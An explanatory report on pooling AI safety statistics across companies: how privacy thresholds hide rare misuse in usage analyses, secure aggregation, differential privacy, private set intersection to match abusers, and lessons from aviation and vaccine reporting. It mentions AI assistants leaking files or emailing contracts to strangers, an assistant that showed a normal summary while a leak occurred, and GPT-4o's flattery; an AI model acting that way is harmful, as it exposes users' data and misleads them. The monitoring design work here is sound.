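If each interaction could have five labels, the threshold would rise to 55. A label such as "sent a contract to a stranger" would then stay hidden until dozens of contracts had leaked.

The noise doesn't grow with the amount of data, so a total's relative accuracy depends on the number of cases, not their share of all interactions. If an assistant leaks files in 100 of a million interactions, a total published at ε = 1 would usually be within two or three of the true figure, and an auditor could calculate a good leak rate from it. But someone must choose "leaked a file" as a category beforehand. Otherwise the label's appearance would itself reveal that somebody's data contained such a case, which is why unplanned categories need a threshold.

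Sampling also hides rare events. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, a harm that occurred 1,000 times would turn up only two or three times, too few to meet any sensible minimum cluster size.

Harms that many accounts share can still pass the threshold, as the search-engine spam did, but the four intrusions that Anthropic found in 481 million transcripts would not have. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and Anthropic's safety staff remove the thresholds when looking for abuse. The version that outsiders can use keeps the thresholds, so it is the least able to reveal a rare disaster.

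Lowering the thresholds for everyone would expose many harmless conversations to reveal a few harmful ones. It seems better to keep the thresholds for published results and let a few authorised investigators search below them, with a record of each access. Companies could also publish how many clusters they withheld and how many conversations those contained. In Mehta's test, the minimum cluster size removed 41% of the clusters but only about 7% of the planted canaries. A reader told only that 93% of the data had survived would not know that two-fifths of the subjects were missing.

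## Computing safety statistics across companies

Serious failures can be so rare that no single company sees enough of them to estimate a rate. Suppose a company has logged ten million independent interactions with its email assistant and found no leaks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is 3 in ten million, or about 1 in 3.3 million. If five companies have the same record and the same underlying leak rate, pooling their data lowers the bound to 3 in fifty million, or about 1 in 17 million.

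The assumption that the assistants share a rate matters because the pooled bound applies only to their average. Four of the assistants could never leak while the fifth leaks an average of three times in every ten million interactions, and the fifth company would still have a 5% chance of a clean record like this one. The formula also assumes that interactions are independent. If attacks come in waves, ten million interactions from a quiet month are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

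Pooling also helps companies notice changes. If leaks at each of five companies rise from 8 one month to 13 the next, no company can rule out chance from its own count, but the pooled rise from 40 to 65 is very unlikely to be chance.

### Adding up counts that stay secret

Companies may not want competitors to know how many leaks they had. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals a total but not the individual contributions to it. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) starts from a simple version, which works as follows for three companies with 12, 5 and 30 leaks.

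Two servers, run by different organisations, add up the companies' counts. Each company sends server 1 a random number below 1,000 and sends server 2 the number that brings the sum to its true count. Sums wrap around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12.

| | True count | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12 | 734 | 278 |
| Company B | 5 | 391 | 614 |
| Company C | 30 | 86 | 944 |
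| Sum, after wrapping | 47 | 211 | 836 |

The servers publish 211 and 836, which add up to 1,047, or 47 after wrapping. Server 1 learns nothing about company A from the number 734, because any count from 0 to 999 could have produced it.

If the servers collude, they can add 734 and 278 to recover company A's 12. Privacy therefore requires at least one honest server. Both must be honest for the total to be correct, since either could change its sum before publishing it.

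A company can also lie. If company C splits the number 3 instead of 30, the total comes to 20 and nobody can tell. Prio's main advance is a short proof, attached to each contribution, that lets the servers check that the hidden number lies within an allowed range. This stops company C from submitting minus 40 to cancel out the other companies' leaks, but it doesn't stop the company from submitting 3, which is within the range. Only someone with access to company C's log could discover that lie, so secure aggregation still needs auditors.

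*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a protocol that different organisations' software can follow. It is still an Internet-Draft. Version 20 is dated 21 October 2026, and the IETF's status page records working group consensus but also lists open issues and a need for another revision. The protocol relies on a second draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), for the cryptography used to compute sums, averages and histograms. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was an early user. It planned to run one server itself and have a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, run the other, according to *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023).

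The protocol suits browsers better than AI companies because it protects contributors only when there are many of them. In the example, company A can subtract its own 12 leaks from the total of 47 and learn that the other two companies had 35 between them. With only two members, each would learn the other's exact count. If a fourth company joined and the monthly total rose from 47 to 61, everyone could reasonably guess that the newcomer had about 14 leaks.

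One remedy is to collect counts from deployers instead of model providers. If 4,000 employers each had their harness submit a monthly count, an employer that subtracted its own count from the total would learn almost nothing about any other employer's. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that an attacker could submit reports from invented contributors to distort the total or isolate a real contributor's count. The servers would therefore have to check that each report came from a genuine customer.

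The servers also shouldn't share a cloud supplier that could read both halves of the data. This is awkward for AI because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both cloud storage and AI models.

### Noise for people and for companies

An exact total can still reveal something about a person. Someone who knows about 46 of the 47 leaks can work out that there was one more. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a result, which here requires adding random noise to the total.

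The usual choice for a count is Laplace noise, which is most likely to be near zero and becomes exponentially less likely further away. Its scale is the most that one person can add to the count, divided by epsilon. If each person contributes at most one leak and epsilon is 1, the scale is 1, and the chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is:

Pr(|noise| > t) = e^(−t)

This equals 5% when t is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. The published figure is therefore within about 3 of the true figure in 95% of cases, which here means between 44 and 50. If one person could contribute ten leaks, the margin would be 30.

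Whoever adds the noise knows the exact total. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each server add its own noise, so that the protection survives if one server is dishonest. Adding two independent sets of Laplace noise increases the 95% margin from about 3 to about 4.

Statistics are much less accurate when every contributor adds noise to its data before sending it. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a million phones, 1% of which have a sensitive app. If each phone reports whether it has the app but flips its answer 49% of the time, then about a third of the time the analyst will wrongly conclude that no phone has it.

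Noise at this scale protects people but does little to hide a company's count. To hide whether company C had 30 leaks or none, the noise would have to be scaled to the largest count any company might report. If that is 50, the margin of error at epsilon 1 is 150, which makes a total of 47 useless. Companies that want to hide their counts have to rely on honest servers and a large membership.

### What has to match before anyone adds

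The companies need a common definition of the event they are counting before any of this mathematics can help. For email leaks, they would have to decide whether to count a file sent to a former employee, and whether to count an email that the office suite blocked. Blocked emails probably belong in a separate count of near misses.

Companies also need classifiers with known error rates. Suppose two assistants both leak in 1 of every 1,000 interactions. Company A's classifier catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless interactions. Company B's catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01%. Company A will report about 1,900 leaks per million interactions and company B about 700, although their assistants leak equally often. The companies could run their classifiers on the same set of invented, hand-labelled transcripts and correct their counts for the measured errors. This wouldn't expose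 any real conversations, but the error rates might differ on real ones.

Companies need to define the denominator of a leak rate as carefully as they count the leaks. Agreeing that a unit of use is one interaction isn't enough, because many interactions offer no opportunity for a leak. Suppose two companies each have 20 leaks in a million interactions, and a leak is possible only when the assistant can send email. If company A allows email in 100,000 of its interactions and company B in 800,000, then company A has 200 leaks per million interactions where a leak was possible, and company B has 25.

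Self-driving cars show what happens when people skip these steps. California required companies testing such cars to report their mileage and each "disengagement", when the automated system stopped driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues object to using these records to rank companies in their September 2026 position paper, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. The companies tested on different routes and in different conditions, and the state did not design the reports for comparison. Federal crash reports do not include mileage, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes.

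Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses operational data to compare systems first write an "evaluation contract", which states the claim and the conditions the data must meet to support it. The contract covers five kinds of mismatch. The last column of this table applies them to email leaks.

| Mismatch | In driving | In a pooled leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement isn't a crash | A blocked email isn't a leak |
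| Exposure | Crash reports lack mileage | Some interactions offer no chance to leak |
| Domain | Companies test in different places | A law firm's mail differs from a shop's |
| Capture | Companies differ in what they learn about crashes | Classifiers miss different leaks |
| Governance | The operator holds the mileage | The company defines and counts its own leaks |

An analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver avoids the exposure problem by comparing crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. But Waymo supplied the mileage and took part in the analysis. Lin and colleagues don't think this invalidates such work, since outsiders often can't do it without the operator's data, but they want open methods and independent replication where possible.

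The paper presents no new measurements and acknowledges that nobody has shown how well the contract works outside driving. Still, its most practical advice, which clearly applies to usage logs, is that companies should decide what they will want to compare before they deploy a system, because they often can't recover a denominator they didn't record.

### One leak, three reports

The model provider, the employer and the office suite's operator might each report the email leak. A server that sees only random shares can't detect that three of the 47 leaks reported to it are the same leak. The aggregation protocol gives each report a random identifier and rejects repeats, but two companies' reports on one leak have different identifiers. Public federal crash data can also contain duplicates, since several companies may report the same crash.

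The simplest way to avoid counting a leak twice is to have only the deployer count it, with the model provider reporting only leaks at deployers that aren't members. Where that isn't practical, companies can compare trace identifiers, the random numbers that link their records of one interaction. If a provider records 30 leaks, deployers record 25, and 18 appear in both lists, the true total is 37 rather than 55. The denominator needs the same correction, since both companies may have counted every interaction.

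### Matching one abuser across companies

A fraudster might write phishing emails with one company's model and build the fake website with another's, so neither company sees enough to act. To discover this, the companies would have to compare their customer lists, which they can't do openly. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the entries that several lists share without revealing the rest.

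*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a version of private set intersection for universities and other institutions under attack from the same internet addresses. It reveals an address only if that address appears on at least a chosen number of the institutions' lists. In a test on real connection logs from 33 institutions, the largest with 144,045 addresses, it finished in 170 seconds, while the previous best method would have taken days.

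With a threshold of two companies, the arithmetic is simple. The companies share a secret key that the coordinator doesn't have, and use it to turn each account's email address into a number. Company 1 sends that number to the coordinator and company 2 sends twice its number. If both have the same fraudster, whose number is 417, the coordinator receives 417 and 834. It doubles the first, subtracts the second and gets zero, which signals a match. If company 2's entry is a different person with the number 650, the result is 834 − 1,300, which isn't zero. The coordinator tells both companies which of their entries matched but never sees the address. (The real system does this with far larger numbers that wrap around, and sorts entries into bins to limit the pairs it has to try.)

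If either company gives the coordinator the key, they can test likely email addresses against everything the coordinator has received. Arpaci and colleagues offer a second version that distributes the keys among several parties. It stays private if at least one of those parties refuses to collude with the coordinator, but it requires more communication.

Neither version stops a company from adding names to its list out of curiosity. A company could enter a rival's suspected customers and see which ones match. A higher threshold makes this harder, because more companies would need to have the same entry.

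The universities' rule of thumb, that an outside address contacting several universities' internal machines is probably malicious, also doesn't carry over to AI. Earlier research found that this test catches 95% of attacks on multiple institutions, but many honest people have accounts with three AI companies. The companies should therefore match only accounts they have already flagged for abuse, and treat a match as a reason to investigate. Matching will still miss an abuser who uses a new email address and payment card at each company.

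### How airlines pool their data

Airlines already pool safety data without this kind of cryptography. The FAA and the industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the airlines' data and combines them with the FAA's own records. The airlines' data include recordings from routine flights and voluntary safety reports by staff.

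An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the industry's rate, but can't see any other airline's. The FAA sees combined results without airlines' names and has agreed not to use the data for punishment. Since 2012, US law has protected such data from freedom-of-information requests.

One early study mapped cockpit terrain warnings over northern California, and the FAA used the results to revise procedures there. An individual airline would have seen only its own warnings and couldn't have changed the airspace by itself.

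Because MITRE can see the underlying records, it can remove duplicates, check definitions and reanalyse old data to answer new questions. Two servers that add up random shares can do none of this. But everyone has to trust MITRE with those records. A version for AI could reduce the risk by giving the trusted organisation coded events and denominators but no conversations.

Pooling data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In 2013 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own safety inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB examined records of earlier flights there and found 85 cases in just over three years in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

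### What AI companies share now

AI companies have nothing comparable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help one company block an attack that another has already seen, but it doesn't show how often such attacks occur. The forum does not appear to publish pooled incident counts with the denominators needed to calculate rates.

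Public sources don't provide enough data to compute safety statistics across companies. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have released some anonymised usage statistics but that disclosure is limited overall. The main public incident databases are voluntary and aren't interoperable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for companies to go beyond "high-level promises of cooperation" and for a dedicated organisation for sharing AI security information, with agreed incident categories and ways to share details without exposing trade secrets.

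Competition law is one obstacle, because denominators show how much business each company does, and competitors who exchange such figures can use them to coordinate prices or divide up customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends an exemption for sharing safety information in good faith, modelled on the one for cyber threats in the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Law Reform Institute had drafted such a provision by May 2025. The 2015 act's own future is uncertain, since Congress let it lapse in September 2025 before renewing it temporarily.

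A careful design may remove much of the risk even without new law. US antitrust agencies used to consider some exchanges of price and cost data safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and no company's data made up more than a quarter of any statistic. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but its conditions are still a sensible checklist. The three companies in the example would not meet them, because there are too few companies and company C accounts for 64% of the leaks.

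Liability is harder to address through technical design. Secure aggregation hides a company's count from competitors, but a court could still order the company to disclose it, just as it could with an incident report to SAFE.

Companies also have little incentive to report accurately, because one that improves its classifier will report more leaks and look worse. Letting only contributors see the results and compare their own rates gives companies a reason to join, but not to count honestly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that insurers could help, since they already collect claims from many companies and profit from preventing losses. It cites research programmes in road safety and anaesthesia that rely on insurers' data. Insurers could make accurate reporting a condition of cover, but claims alone would leave out near misses and any leak that nobody noticed.

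### Reports from users

Users can report problems without any agreement among companies. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent channel through which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system. The company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run it. Whoever runs it would look for patterns across the reports and commit in advance to acting on certain findings. An outside body could use one form for every company's chatbot, which would at least make the reports comparable.

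This could reveal problems that no company has a category for. Users noticed that GPT-4o had become overly flattering, and their complaints spread quickly on social media because the replies were funny or alarming. A fault that affects few people or makes a dull story is unlikely to get the same attention there.

VAERS, the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines, shows why someone has to analyse reports together. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, but only a later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the risk was mainly in younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes complaints to the bank concerned and concentrates on getting each one answered. Researchers have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted.

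User reports can't replace logs. The employee in the email case saw a normal summary and would have had nothing to report. People also differ in how readily they complain, and a count of complaints doesn't show how many people used the product. If one chatbot gets 300 complaints and another gets 100, but the first has six times as many users, the first has half as many complaints per user. Companies could supply user numbers even if they never agree on how to count a leak.
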